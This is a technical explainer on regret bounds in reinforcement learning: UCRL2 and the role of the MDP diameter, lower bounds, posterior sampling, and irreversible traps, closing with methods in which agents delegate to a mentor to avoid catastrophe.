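The effect also occurs without discounting. Liu and Su give an undiscounted version in which the benchmark on each step is the best gain from the current state. In the Bad version, that benchmark is 0.5 in W and 0 in X, so a fall again adds 0.5 once and nothing afterwards. They note that existing analyses assume at least a weakly communicating MDP. The best gain is then the same from every state, so using the learner's current state to set the benchmark makes no difference, but it does matter when there are traps.

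### Does average loss repair the definition?

The PAC-MDP count relies on expected values, not the rewards an agent actually receives. Strehl and Littman proposed a measure based on the received rewards, called average loss. For each step of a run, they take the optimal value of the current state and subtract the discounted reward the agent collected from that step to the end of the run. The average loss is the mean of these differences. They describe a bound on it as a guarantee on the agent's actual return compared with an optimal agent's.

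Low sample complexity provably implies low average loss. If an algorithm makes at most C mistakes, and each loses at most 1/(1 − γ), the mistakes add at most C/(T(1 − γ)) to the average loss over T steps. This falls below ε once T exceeds C/(ε(1 − γ)). The other steps are near-optimal, and random variation in returns nearly averages out over a long run.

The proof averages the loss over many steps, so the one-time loss from entering a trap becomes negligible. If the agent tries at once in the Bad version, it loses 50 on the first step and 0 on every later step. Its average loss is 0.005 after 10,000 steps and keeps falling for as long as it remains in X. Yet its return is 0, while an optimal agent placed in W would have had a return of 50. The learner is near-optimal on average only when compared with an optimal agent that is moved to each state the learner visits.

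The trapped agent even has a lower average loss than the optimal one. An agent that always stays in W has an average loss of about 0.5 over the same 10,000 steps, because the measure ignores rewards after the end of the run. This doesn't affect the trapped agent, which has no future rewards. Strehl and Littman's proof uses an adjusted measure that adds the optimal policy's expected future reward from a state the agent reaches later. The adjustment reduces the loss of the agent in W to zero but doesn't change the loss of the agent in X, where the future reward is zero.

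The table compares two agents in the Bad version over 10,000 steps, with γ = 0.99.

| Measure | Tries on step 1 | Tries on step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-MDP mistakes, for ε = 1 | 1 | 390 |
| γ-regret of Liu and Su | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discounted regret of He and colleagues | 50 | about 5,000 |
| Average loss of Strehl and Littman | 0.005 | about 0.5 |
| Regret against the best gain from W | 5,000 | about 4,500 |

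Regret against the best gain from W is the only measure by which the early fall is the worse of the two, and the only one that keeps rising after the fall. After a million steps, it would be about 500,000 for either agent. The number of mistakes and the two discounted regrets would not change, and the average loss would drop to a hundredth of its present value.

### The case for judging from the current state

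Strehl and Littman describe an environment in which the first action leads to one of two separate sets of states, one with generally large rewards and one with generally small ones. A learner that knows nothing about the environment can only guess which action to take. Counting a wrong guess against it would, in their words, be "unfairly penalizing" it, and the score would reflect luck more than learning. Similarly, they don't require near-optimal discounted reward from the initial state, because early mistakes are inevitable in an unknown environment and discounting makes it impossible to recover from them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that when regret is counted from the start, the general problem is not learnable, because an agent can get caught in a trap.

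This defence is sound when the agent must choose blindly. It fits stay-or-try less well, because an agent in W learns after one step of staying that it can get 0.5 per step for as long as it likes. Whether trying is worthwhile depends on how likely X is to be good. If nine out of ten such environments were Bad, trying would yield 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 on average, against 50 for staying, so a sensible agent would stay. It would then fail the PAC-MDP test, which requires success in every MDP of the class, however rare.

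An agent could weigh such odds if it had a probability distribution over the environments it might face. Its goal could then be to maximise expected discounted reward given that distribution. Strehl and colleagues call this goal extremely difficult and tractable only in highly specialised cases, and they present the PAC-MDP criterion as a relaxed but still useful goal. The criterion's comparison from the current state is thus partly a concession to what theorists can prove and compute.

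### What the guarantee does promise

Even inside a trap, a PAC-MDP algorithm cannot keep overlooking a better option that is still within reach. If X offered one action with a reward of 0.1 per step and another with a reward of 0.2, choosing the first forever would have a value of 10 and choosing the second a value of 20. An agent that always chose the first would make a mistake on every step, so the algorithm must, with high probability, learn to choose the second after a bounded number of mistakes. The guarantee does not limit how bad the agent's situation may be.

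A finite diameter would supply such a limit. From any state s, the agent can travel back to its starting state s₀ in at most D steps on average and behave optimally from there. Each step of the journey multiplies the value of what follows by γ. With rewards that are never negative, this gives

V*(s) ≥ γ^D · V*(s₀),

where variation in the length of the journey can only help. With γ = 0.99 and D = 10, the agent can never be in a state whose optimal value is less than about 90% of the optimal value at the start. Being near-optimal from the current state then comes close to being near-optimal from the start. With D = 100, the figure drops to 37%. In the Bad version without a return, D is infinite and the lower limit is zero, which is exactly the value of X.

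## How does the diameter enter the regret of UCRL2?

Regret is measured against the best gain achievable from the starting state, so a learner that ends up somewhere poor still incurs regret there. Jaksch and colleagues therefore thought that an interesting regret bound probably needs a finite diameter D. A learner that explores a poor action may land in a bad part of the environment and then need up to D steps to return to a good one. With rewards between 0 and 1, one experiment can lose about D units of reward.

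UCRL2 limits the total of such losses without taking D as an input. Its regret grows as the square root of T, whereas the guarantees for E3 and R-max give at best regret that grows as T^(2/3).

### How the algorithm runs

UCRL2 takes as input only the states, the actions and the permitted failure probability δ. It divides its single run into episodes, and the agent follows one policy throughout each episode. The agent is not reset to a starting state when an episode ends.

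At the start of an episode, on step t, the agent has tried action a in state s some number of times, N. From its records it calculates the average reward r̂ and the observed frequencies p̂ of the next states. It then treats as plausible every mean reward r̃ and every set of transition probabilities p̃ that satisfy

|r̃ − r̂| ≤ √( 7·log(2SAt/δ) / (2N) ) and ‖p̃ − p̂‖₁ ≤ √( 14·S·log(2At/δ) / N ),

with N = 1 for an untried action. The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences over all next states, which is at most 2 for two probability distributions.

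These confidence regions shrink slowly. With S = 10, A = 4 and δ = 0.05, if the agent has tried an action fewer than 500 times by step 10,000, the region for that action still contains every possible distribution.

The set of plausible MDPs contains every MDP whose rewards and transitions all lie within these regions. At step t, the true MDP lies outside this set with probability at most δ/(15t⁶). UCRL2 looks for the plausible MDP with the highest achievable gain and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. R-max also uses optimism in the face of uncertainty, but only about actions it has not tried often enough, whereas UCRL2 is optimistic about every action to the extent that its data allow.

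An episode ends when the number of times the agent has used some action in some state has doubled since the episode began. An action never before tried in a state ends the episode after one use. This rule limits the number of episodes to SA·log₂(8T/(SA)), which is about 1,100 in a billion steps for S = 10 and A = 4. Frequent policy changes could add to the regret, because the agent may have to cross the environment each time before the new policy yields more reward.

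### Extended value iteration

The set of plausible MDPs is infinite, so the agent cannot solve them one by one. Jaksch and colleagues merge them into a single MDP in which the planner chooses both the agent's action and the plausible reward and transition probabilities that go with it. They solve it with a procedure called extended value iteration. It starts with u₀(s) = 0 for every state and repeats

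uᵢ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ largest plausible reward + max over plausible p of Σ p(s′)·uᵢ(s′) ].

The number uᵢ(s) is the highest expected reward the agent could collect in i steps from s if the environment were as favourable as the data allow.

The planner can easily find the most favourable p by adding as much probability as the region allows to the state with the highest current value and taking it away from the states with the lowest. If the region has a radius of 0.2 and the best state has an estimated probability of 0.3, the planner uses 0.4. It can add only half the radius because the sum of differences counts both the probability added and the probability removed. The procedure stops when all values rise by nearly the same amount from one round to the next, and that amount is close to the optimistic gain.

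The convergence theorem assumes that the plausible set contains at least one communicating MDP, which Jaksch and colleagues take to be the true one. This assumption always holds because every confidence region has a positive width. The set therefore includes some MDP in which every action has at least a tiny chance of leading to any state, and UCRL2 can compute a plan even in an environment where the agent can't return to some states after leaving them. The regret proof, however, requires the true MDP itself to be communicating.

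### Where D appears in the proof

Write g̃ for the optimistic gain. As long as the true MDP is plausible, g̃ is at least the true best gain g*, apart from a small planning error. The regret on a step is therefore at most about g̃ minus the reward the agent receives. Once extended value iteration has converged, each round adds about g̃ to every value:

g̃ ≈ r̃(s) + Σ p̃(s′)·u(s′) − u(s).

Errors in the rewards contribute a term without D. What remains of the regret on a step in state s is about

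Σ (p̃(s′) − p(s′))·u(s′) + [ Σ p(s′)·u(s′) − u(s) ],

where p stands for the true probabilities. The sum before the brackets is the error in the transition model, weighted by how much the planner values each next state. The bracket is the change in value that the agent should expect from its next real move.

Both parts depend on how far apart the values of two states can be, and this is where Jaksch and colleagues bring in the diameter. They prove that in every round

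max over s of u(s) − min over s of u(s) ≤ D.

The planner's values for any two states differ by at most D. From the lower-valued state, an agent can reach the other in at most D steps on average and then follow the best plan from there. The planner can use this route because the merged MDP contains all the real transitions. The agent misses at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way, so it loses at most D on average.

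In the Bad version of stay-or-try with a return probability of 0.01, the diameter D is 100, and planning with the true model gives W a value at most 50 higher than X's. If there is no way back from X to W, the argument does not bound this difference.

Over an episode, the expected changes in value add up to random fluctuations plus the difference in value between the last and first states, which is at most D. Over all episodes, the total is at most about D·√(T·log(T/δ)), plus D for each episode.

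The model error is larger. Since p̃ and p both add up to 1, shifting all values by a constant changes nothing, so the proof can centre them between −D/2 and D/2. Both p̃ and p lie within one radius of p̂. The model error on one step is therefore at most

D·√( 14·S·log(2AT/δ) / N ).

Summing 1/√N over all steps gives at most (1 + √2)·√(SAT), which is close to the sum when the agent spreads its T steps evenly over all S·A combinations. Multiplying this by D·√S gives a bound of order D·S·√(AT), apart from the logarithm. One factor of √S comes from the width of the confidence regions and the other from the number of states the agent has to learn about. D appears because it limits how much reward the agent can lose by being wrong about where an action leads.

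### The upper bound in numbers

With probability at least 1 − δ, from any starting state and for any T above 1, UCRL2 satisfies

Regret(T) ≤ 34·D·S·√( A·T·log(T/δ) ).

With S = 10, A = 4, D = 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 13,600·√(T·log(20T)). Even an agent that earned nothing would have a regret of at most T, so the bound is informative only once it is less than T. This takes about 4.7 billion steps, or 15 years for an agent that acts ten times a second.

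Some of this comes from rounding to simplify the formula. Adding up the terms of the proof before the last simplifications lowers the figure to about 340 million steps. UCRL2 may also learn much faster than the theorem guarantees, since the bound has to hold for the worst MDP of this size and diameter.

The required T grows slightly faster than D² because of the logarithm. It is about 560 billion steps for D = 200 and about 64 trillion for D = 2,000. The required T also scales roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the target average regret per step, so guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 per step for D = 20 again requires about 560 billion steps.

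Stay-or-try with a return has S = 2, A = 2 and D = 1/p. For the Bad version and δ = 0.05, the bound gives these results:

| Return probability p | Diameter D | Expected regret from one "try" | Steps until the bound drops below T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 | 18 million |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50.5 | 2.3 billion |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 5,000 | 32 trillion |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | about 500,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

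The theorem covers all four cases because each has a finite diameter. However, its guarantee depends on recovery, so it is useful only for runs much longer than the recovery time.

### Logarithmic regret

Jaksch and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the gap between the gain of the best policy and that of the second-best, here written Δ:

E[Regret(T)] < 34²·D²·S²·A·log(T)/Δ + a constant.

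UCRL2's gap-dependent regret bound grows only with the logarithm of T, but it depends on D squared. For the 10-state example with a gap of Δ = 0.1, its main term at a trillion steps is about 51 billion, compared with 75 billion for the square-root bound. The bound also has an additive constant that depends on how long each policy's average reward takes to settle near its gain, so the constant can be large in an environment where recovery is slow.

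More recent work has replaced D²S²A/Δ with a number K(M) calculated for the particular MDP. Boone and Maillard proved that no reasonable algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than K(M)·log(T). They found K(M) much harder to describe for communicating MDPs than for ergodic ones, because in a communicating MDP the agent may have to travel to a state deliberately, and its visits have to respect the available routes. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm whose regret is K(M)·log(T), apart from terms that grow more slowly, in every communicating MDP. This result does not establish how long an agent must run before its regret follows that rate.

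### Why every learner pays for the diameter

The dependence on D is not just a weakness of UCRL2. According to the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues, for any algorithm and any S ≥ 10, A ≥ 10, D ≥ 20·log_A(S) and T ≥ DSA, there is an MDP with diameter D in which

E[Regret(T)] ≥ 0.015·√(DSAT).

The condition on D is needed because the diameter cannot be arbitrarily small. An agent with A actions can reach only a limited number of states in a few steps, so D is always at least log_A(S) − 3.

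The construction uses blocks of two states, with rewards 0 and 1. In the rewarding state, every action leads back to the other state with probability q = 4/D. In the unrewarding state, about half of the actions are candidates, and each leads to the rewarding state with probability q. An agent in such a block spends half its time in each state, so its gain is 0.5. Further actions connect the S/2 blocks as a tree. In only one block, one candidate action leads to the rewarding state with probability q + ε instead, and the learner has to find it.

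For S = 10, A = 10 and D = 20, the learner faces 20 candidates with a success probability of 0.2. If T is 10,000, the proof sets ε to 0.004, so the better action succeeds with probability 0.204 and raises the gain from 0.5 to about 0.505. Distinguishing 0.204 from 0.2 takes on the order of q/ε² = 12,500 trials. The learner has about 5,000 trials to divide among all 20 candidates, so it will probably not find the better one.

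A larger diameter makes the problem harder because successes become rarer but last longer. Each success yields about 1/q = D/4 steps of reward, so a small difference ε in success probability changes the gain by about ε/(4q). The largest ε that the learner cannot detect in T steps is of order √(q·SA/T). The loss per step is therefore of order √(DSA/T), which adds up to order √(DSAT) over T steps.

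The published proof has an error in the constant. Its last line establishes a bound of 0.015·√(D′kA′T), where D′ = D/4 is the diameter of one block, k is the number of blocks and A′ is the number of candidates in each. Since D′kA′ is at most DSA/16, the printed proof gives at most a quarter of the stated coefficient. The error does not change the order of growth.

*Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) obtains higher coefficients from a similar construction. It arranges the blocks as a binary tree and accounts separately for the time the learner spends travelling between them. It proves a coefficient of 0.0200 for even S ≥ 40, A ≥ 10, sufficiently large D and T ≥ 25·DSA, and 0.0291 under stricter conditions, including S ≥ 100 and A ≥ 100.

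### The gap between the bounds

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, UCRL2's upper bound on regret is √(DS) times the lower bound. Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right powers of S and D.

The factor √(DS) accounts for the smaller part of the numerical gap between the bounds. For S = 40, A = 10, D = 64 and δ = 0.05, UCRL2's bound drops below T after about 2.4 trillion steps. At that point the lower bound of Shihab and colleagues is about 5 million, smaller by a factor of roughly 480,000. Of this, √(DS) contributes a factor of only about 51, and the constants and the logarithm contribute the rest. Shihab and colleagues caution against treating such a ratio as a measure of inefficiency, because UCRL2's bound holds with high probability and includes a logarithm, while the lower bound concerns expected regret and has no logarithm.

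One way to narrow the gap is to use tighter confidence intervals. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2019) analyses UCRL2B, which has a separate confidence interval for each transition, narrower when the transition is rare. Suppose an agent in the 10-state example has tried an action 10,000 times in its first million steps, and 1% of these attempts led to a particular state. UCRL2's confidence region allows the true probability to be as high as 27%, while UCRL2B's allows at most about 3%.

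The resulting bound is of the order of

√(DΓSAT) + D²S²A,

leaving out logarithms and an unspecified constant. Γ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. In a grid world where each move leads to one of at most five squares, Γ is 5 however large the grid. If any state can follow any other, Γ equals S.

The factor D becomes √D because large losses of value cannot occur close together. One step can lower the value of the agent's state by nearly D, but the agent then typically needs on the order of D steps before it can lose that much again.

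For large diameters, the term D²S²A matters more than this improvement. The term grows only logarithmically with T, so it becomes negligible in the long run. But UCRL2B's bound cannot drop below T until T exceeds D²S²A, and UCRL2's bound needs a number of steps of the same order. UCRL2B therefore has a better guarantee for very long runs, but there is no proof that its guarantee becomes informative much earlier than UCRL2's.

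*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) closed the gap in D and S with a regret bound of order √(DSAT), up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm must solve an optimisation problem for which no efficient method is known. Shihab and colleagues credit Boone and Zhang (2024) with a tractable algorithm that has an equally strong bound, stated in terms of the bias span, which is never larger than D.

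### Posterior sampling and a corrected proof

In posterior sampling, an agent keeps a probability distribution over possible MDPs, updates it with each observation, and plans for an MDP drawn at random from it rather than for the best plausible one. Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, used an optimistic variant. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a number of samples roughly proportional to S for the transitions of each action and plans as if it could choose the best of them. They reported regret of order D·√(SAT) for communicating MDPs, which would have improved on UCRL2 by a factor of √S.

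The proof relied on an incorrect lemma, which gives a bound on the distance ‖p̂ − p‖₁ between observed and true probabilities that does not depend on the number S of possible next states. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, showed that this distance grows with √S when the next states are equally likely. For 101 such states and 10,000 observations, the lemma implies that the distance exceeds 0.024 with probability at most 5%, but the average distance is about 0.08. Zhang and Ji also found the mistake.

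In the journal version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Agrawal and Jia (2022) correct the result and prove a bound of order D·S·√(AT), the same as for UCRL2. They still see a practical advantage because the agent can use any standard planning method instead of extended value iteration. Some papers still cite the stronger 2017 bound in their surveys of related work.

Posterior sampling has a sharper guarantee when the agent is restarted at regular intervals. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) studies runs of fixed length n, where the agent plans each run for a single MDP sampled from its posterior. The agent's regret after K runs is on the order of √(S·A·n³·K), which matches the lower bound for this setting up to logarithmic factors when K is large. This regret is averaged over the agent's prior distribution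 on MDPs, a weaker standard than regret in the worst MDP.

When the agent restarts every n steps, the run length n replaces the diameter in the regret bound, because the restart brings the agent back from any state, however bad. Agrawal and Jia doubt that proofs for restarted agents carry over easily to a single long run. With restarts, the learner and the optimal policy begin each run in the same state, but in a single long run they may end up in entirely different parts of the environment.

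### A huge diameter that does little harm

The diameter can also make a problem look much harder than it is. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process*, Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi (2023) study a processor that serves a queue of jobs. The state is the number of jobs waiting, from 0 to S − 1, and the action is the processor's speed. A higher speed uses more energy, but a job that misses its deadline leaves the queue and incurs a penalty. The queue length changes by at most one job at a time, which makes this a birth-and-death process.

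As the queue in the model gets longer, more jobs drop out and fewer new ones are admitted, so the queue rarely fills up. The expected time to go from an empty queue to a full one grows at least in proportion to S^(S−2), which is 10⁸ for S = 10 and about 2.6 × 10²³ for S = 20. A diameter this large makes UCRL2's general bound useless, although standard learning algorithms often work well on queues.

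Anselmi and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the agent sees a long queue. States that hardly ever occur under any policy contribute little to the gain, so the agent loses little by knowing them poorly. The researchers slightly modified UCRL2 so that the agent knows which transitions are possible, and proved that the main term of its regret is of order √(E₂AT), which includes neither S nor D. E₂ depends on how often jobs arrive and how quickly they expire, and it stays bounded as S grows.

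The full bound still depends on D through a second term, which grows only as T^(1/4) in the long run but contains at least the fourth power of D. If S = 10, D = 10⁸ and the processor has two speeds, the full bound stays above the trivial bound for more than 10³⁷ steps. Anselmi and colleagues acknowledge that this term contains very large quantities. Their result explains why the long-run regret need not depend on the diameter, but it does not guarantee good performance over a realistic run.

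A very large diameter can mean that a state is hard to enter or that it is hard to leave, because the diameter measures only the length of the longest journey between states. In the queue, the longest journey leads into a rare state, which the agent leaves quickly because jobs keep expiring. The slow version of stay-or-try also has a very large diameter, but there the agent enters X in a single step and needs a million steps on average to get out if p = 0.000001.

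## What happens to regret when a reachable state cannot be left?

The diameter D can make UCRL2's regret bound useless in three situations, only one of which rules out a better guarantee. In the mildest, D is finite but very large, so the bound holds but is uninformative until T is enormous. For stay-or-try with a return probability of one in a million, T must reach about 4 × 10¹⁷ steps.

D can also be infinite because the agent can never reach some states, like the impossible wall in Breakout. The agent loses nothing by never visiting them, and other algorithms can learn despite them.

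The harmful case is a reachable trap, as in the Bad version of stay-or-try without a return. A one-way transition alone does not make a trap. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which nobody wants to undo, and calls a multichain MDP "irrecoverable" only if its components have different optimal gains. The diameter is infinite in all these cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish a trap from a harmless one-way transition or an unreachable state, such as an impossible picture.

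### Why no algorithm succeeds in both versions

Suppose an agent starts in W and acts for T steps in stay-or-try without a return. Let τ be the step on which it first tries. Until then, it receives a reward of 0.5 per step in both versions, and nothing it observes depends on which version it is in. So τ has the same probability distribution in both, even if the agent chooses its actions at random.

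In the Bad version, the agent collects 0.5 on each of the τ − 1 steps before it tries, and nothing afterwards:

Regret in Bad = 0.5·T − 0.5·(τ − 1) = 0.5·(T − τ + 1).

In the Good version, it collects the same amount before trying and 1 on each of the T − τ steps in X:

Regret in Good = T − 0.5·(τ − 1) − (T − τ) = 0.5·(τ + 1).

The two regrets add up to 0.5·T + 1, whatever τ is. An agent that never tries has a regret of 0 in Bad and 0.5·T in Good. The expected regrets therefore sum to at least 0.5·T, so every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T/4 in at least one version.

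For a run of 10,000 steps, that is 2,500 units of reward. More computing power or better statistics cannot lower this figure, because data from W contain no information about X. An agent can come very close to that figure by tossing a coin at the start, then trying immediately if it lands heads and never trying if it lands tails. Its expected regret is about T/4 in both versions.

Postponing the decision doesn't help either. If an agent that runs forever tries at some point with probability q, its regret per step approaches 0.5·q in Bad and 0.5·(1 − q) in Good, and these cannot both be small. A milder trap lowers the loss but leaves it proportional to T. If X paid 0.4 per step in Bad instead of 0, entering it would lose only 0.1 per step, but by the same calculation a regret of about T/12 would be unavoidable in one version.

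Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the name "Heaven or Hell" for this kind of problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a pair of environments in which the safe and fatal actions are swapped, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* credits a similar pair to Hutter. With rewards of 1 and 0, an agent has regret of about T/2 in at least one environment of such a pair, because it must take its first step without knowing which action is safe. The safe option in stay-or-try halves this loss but does not make the problem learnable.

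An argument of the same form applies to planners that predict only the average next state. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) studies such planners. Suppose an episode lasts 100 blocks of actions, a risky crossing reaches the goal in 20 blocks, and a safe detour takes 4 blocks longer. Two environments give identical average predictions, but in one of them the crossing has a 10% chance of ending in a state without an exit. Because its predictions are the same, the planner acts the same way in both environments, and its losses across the two add up to at least 4 blocks. A planner that accounts for the irreversible outcome loses nothing in either, so the losses here are due to the planner's model. In stay-or-try, no planner could do better, because the agent has no data about X.

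### From a slow return to no return

If X leads back to W with probability p per step, an agent that tries with n steps left spends an expected

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p

of those steps in X. This is close to 1/p when n is much larger than 1/p, and close to n when n is much smaller. In the Bad version, each of these steps loses 0.5, as does the "try" itself. For an agent that tries on the first of 10,000 steps and never again, the expected losses are:

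| Return probability p | Average time to return | Expected regret | Share of the largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 5.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 50.5 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | about 500 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 steps | about 3,160 | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 steps | about 4,760 | 95% |
| 0 | never | 5,000 | 100% |

The loss grows in proportion to 1/p until the average return time approaches the length of the run. After that it levels off, because the agent has hardly any reward left to lose.

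With p = 0.01, trying at once is a good strategy in both versions, because it loses about 50 units in Bad and is optimal in Good. The conflict between the versions returns as 1/p approaches T.

### Information from elsewhere

The impossibility argument depends on the agent learning nothing about X until it goes there. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, call low regret "trivially impossible" for an online learner in a general MDP, and avoid the problem by letting the learner query a generative model. The learner then needs on the order of

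S·A·(B + H)/ε²

samples, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy whose gain is within ε of optimal from every state. H is the bias span. B is the largest expected number of steps that any policy spends in transient states before it settles. If two actions each lead to a final region only once in 1,000 attempts, B is about 1,000, and the learner needs thousands of samples to find out where they lead. Zurek and Chen prove that no method can avoid the dependence on B.

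An agent can also get the information by starting more than once. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* proposes summing regret over both starts and steps, so that a learner can sacrifice some runs to benefit later ones. If an agent gets 100 runs of 10,000 steps in the Bad version, it can try in the first run and stay in the other 99, for a total regret of 5,000, or 50 per run. The thesis conjectures that the unavoidable loss grows at least in proportion to the number of separate regions, since each may need its own sacrificed run.

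Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions behind existing guarantees for online learners into three groups: recoverable errors, prior knowledge and external help. The first group includes communicating MDPs and periodic resets. They also include criteria that evaluate the learner from its current state, since these don't penalize it for having entered a state it cannot leave.

Prior knowledge may be a list of forbidden actions or a policy that the agent knows is safe. The transition graph that Yu and Heidt give their algorithm is also prior knowledge about danger. They write that an agent could in principle learn the graph by exploring, but an agent in stay-or-try could discover that it can't come back only by trying. External help avoids this difficulty if someone else already knows which transitions are irreversible.

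### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can learn in multichain MDPs with infinitely many states if it can ask a mentor for help. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and is never reset. At each step it sees its state and may ask the mentor, who shows it what they would do there. It learns only from these answers and does not use rewards.

Here, regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately for T steps from the same start. It therefore includes all the reward the agent loses through a fall that the mentor avoids, but not reward that the mentor misses through ignorance. If the mentor never tries in the Good version, an agent that stays in W has no regret, although it gets only half the available reward.

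An agent that may never see exactly the same state twice has to apply answers from one state to another. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalisation:

‖P(s, π_m(s)) − P(s, π_m(s′))‖ ≤ L·‖s − s′‖.

P(s, a) is the probability distribution of the next state, π_m(s) is the mentor's action in s, and L is a constant. The left-hand side is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If L = 2 and two states are 0.01 apart, replacing the mentor's action in one state with the mentor's action from the other changes the chance of a fall by at most 0.02. In the paper's medical example, spots of 3 and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing spots by size alone would violate the assumption, and a description that satisfied it would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know L, but it must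 be able to measure how far its current state is from those it has asked about.

The proof starts from a standard learner that predicts the mentor's action on every step and then receives the correct answer. The learner is given a class of policies that includes the mentor's. If this class has a finite Littlestone dimension d, a measure of its complexity, the learner makes at most d mistakes in a run of any length. A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough if the next state is never too predictable.

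Plaut and colleagues then extend the result in three steps, which they call reductions. The first lets the learner see the answer on only about k randomly chosen steps, which raises the bound on its mistakes by a factor of T/k. For states with a single coordinate, the theorem sets k to T^(3/4). With T = 10¹² and d = 5, the learner asks for the answer on about a billion random steps and makes at most 5,000 mistakes on average.

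Any of these mistakes could be fatal, so the next reduction adds a check. Before acting, the agent looks for a state within distance ε in which the mentor gave the action the agent now proposes. If there is none, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it follows its own proposal, and local generalisation limits the extra risk from a mistake to L·ε. In the example, ε is 10⁻⁶, so with L = 2 the 5,000 mistakes together add at most 0.01 to the expected number of catastrophes. The check requires further questions, because the agent may need an answer for each ε-sized patch of the region it visits.

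The remaining reduction turns low risk into high reward without changing the algorithm. The agent ignores rewards, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The bound on extra risk therefore holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, including definitions chosen to capture a drift into worse states than the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues split regret into the loss from being in worse states and the loss from choosing worse actions in the agent's own states. Ending up in worse states can lose at most the reward of the whole run, so the first loss is at most T times the total extra risk, or 1% of T in the example.

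For states with n coordinates, regret and the number of questions are both of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from logarithms and factors for L, the policy class and the size of the region visited. Both thus grow more slowly than T, and the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. But the regret per step shrinks only as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring the other factors, it falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps for n = 1, a million for n = 2 and 10²² for n = 10. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls just as slowly.

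Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and consider the algorithm unready for practical use. The agent needs a perfect measure of similarity, and reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. The agent also has to see the full state and know the mentor's policy class. They suggest that recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that access to a mentor is not sufficient to avoid catastrophe if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly avoid it. The paper measures success by the product of the chances of survival on each step. This standard is strict, since a 0.1% risk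 per step leaves about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

### Advisors who know more than the agent

Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor. It begins with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and plans as if it were true. It carries out the planned action only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act for that step.

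In stay-or-try, such an advisor never tries in the Bad version but occasionally does in the Good one, say on 1% of steps. While the agent is unsure, it delegates whenever it would like to try, so it learns about the trap from the advisor's choices without risking entering it. If the advisor tries, the agent knows that X is good. If the advisor stays 300 times in a row, the agent has strong evidence for Bad, because this would happen only about 5% of the time in Good.

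Kosoy works with discounted reward. Regret, as a share of the total reward at stake, shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), so making the horizon 1/(1 − γ) ten thousand times longer reduces it by a factor of ten. The same change increases the number of delegated steps tenfold. Regret also grows as N^1.5, up to a logarithmic factor, where N is the number of plausible environments. This is a serious restriction when N is large.

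A learner can also get help by seeing outcomes instead of advice. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the learner specifies a policy and asks to see rollouts showing what would happen if it followed that policy. For a large class of multichain MDPs, the method's regret is of order √T, and it needs to see only on the order of log(T) transitions. In stay-or-try, a single rollout of "try" would show the agent which version it is in. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that both the regret and the number of transitions become linear in T in the worst case, because they depend on a quantity that reflects how bad an irreversible action can be. According to Plaut and colleagues, both Kosoy and Maillard's group also assume finitely many states, and their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of states.

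*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the assumption that the environment is an MDP. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent avoids novel plans because it has little to gain and can't rule out −L. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below, and at random times.

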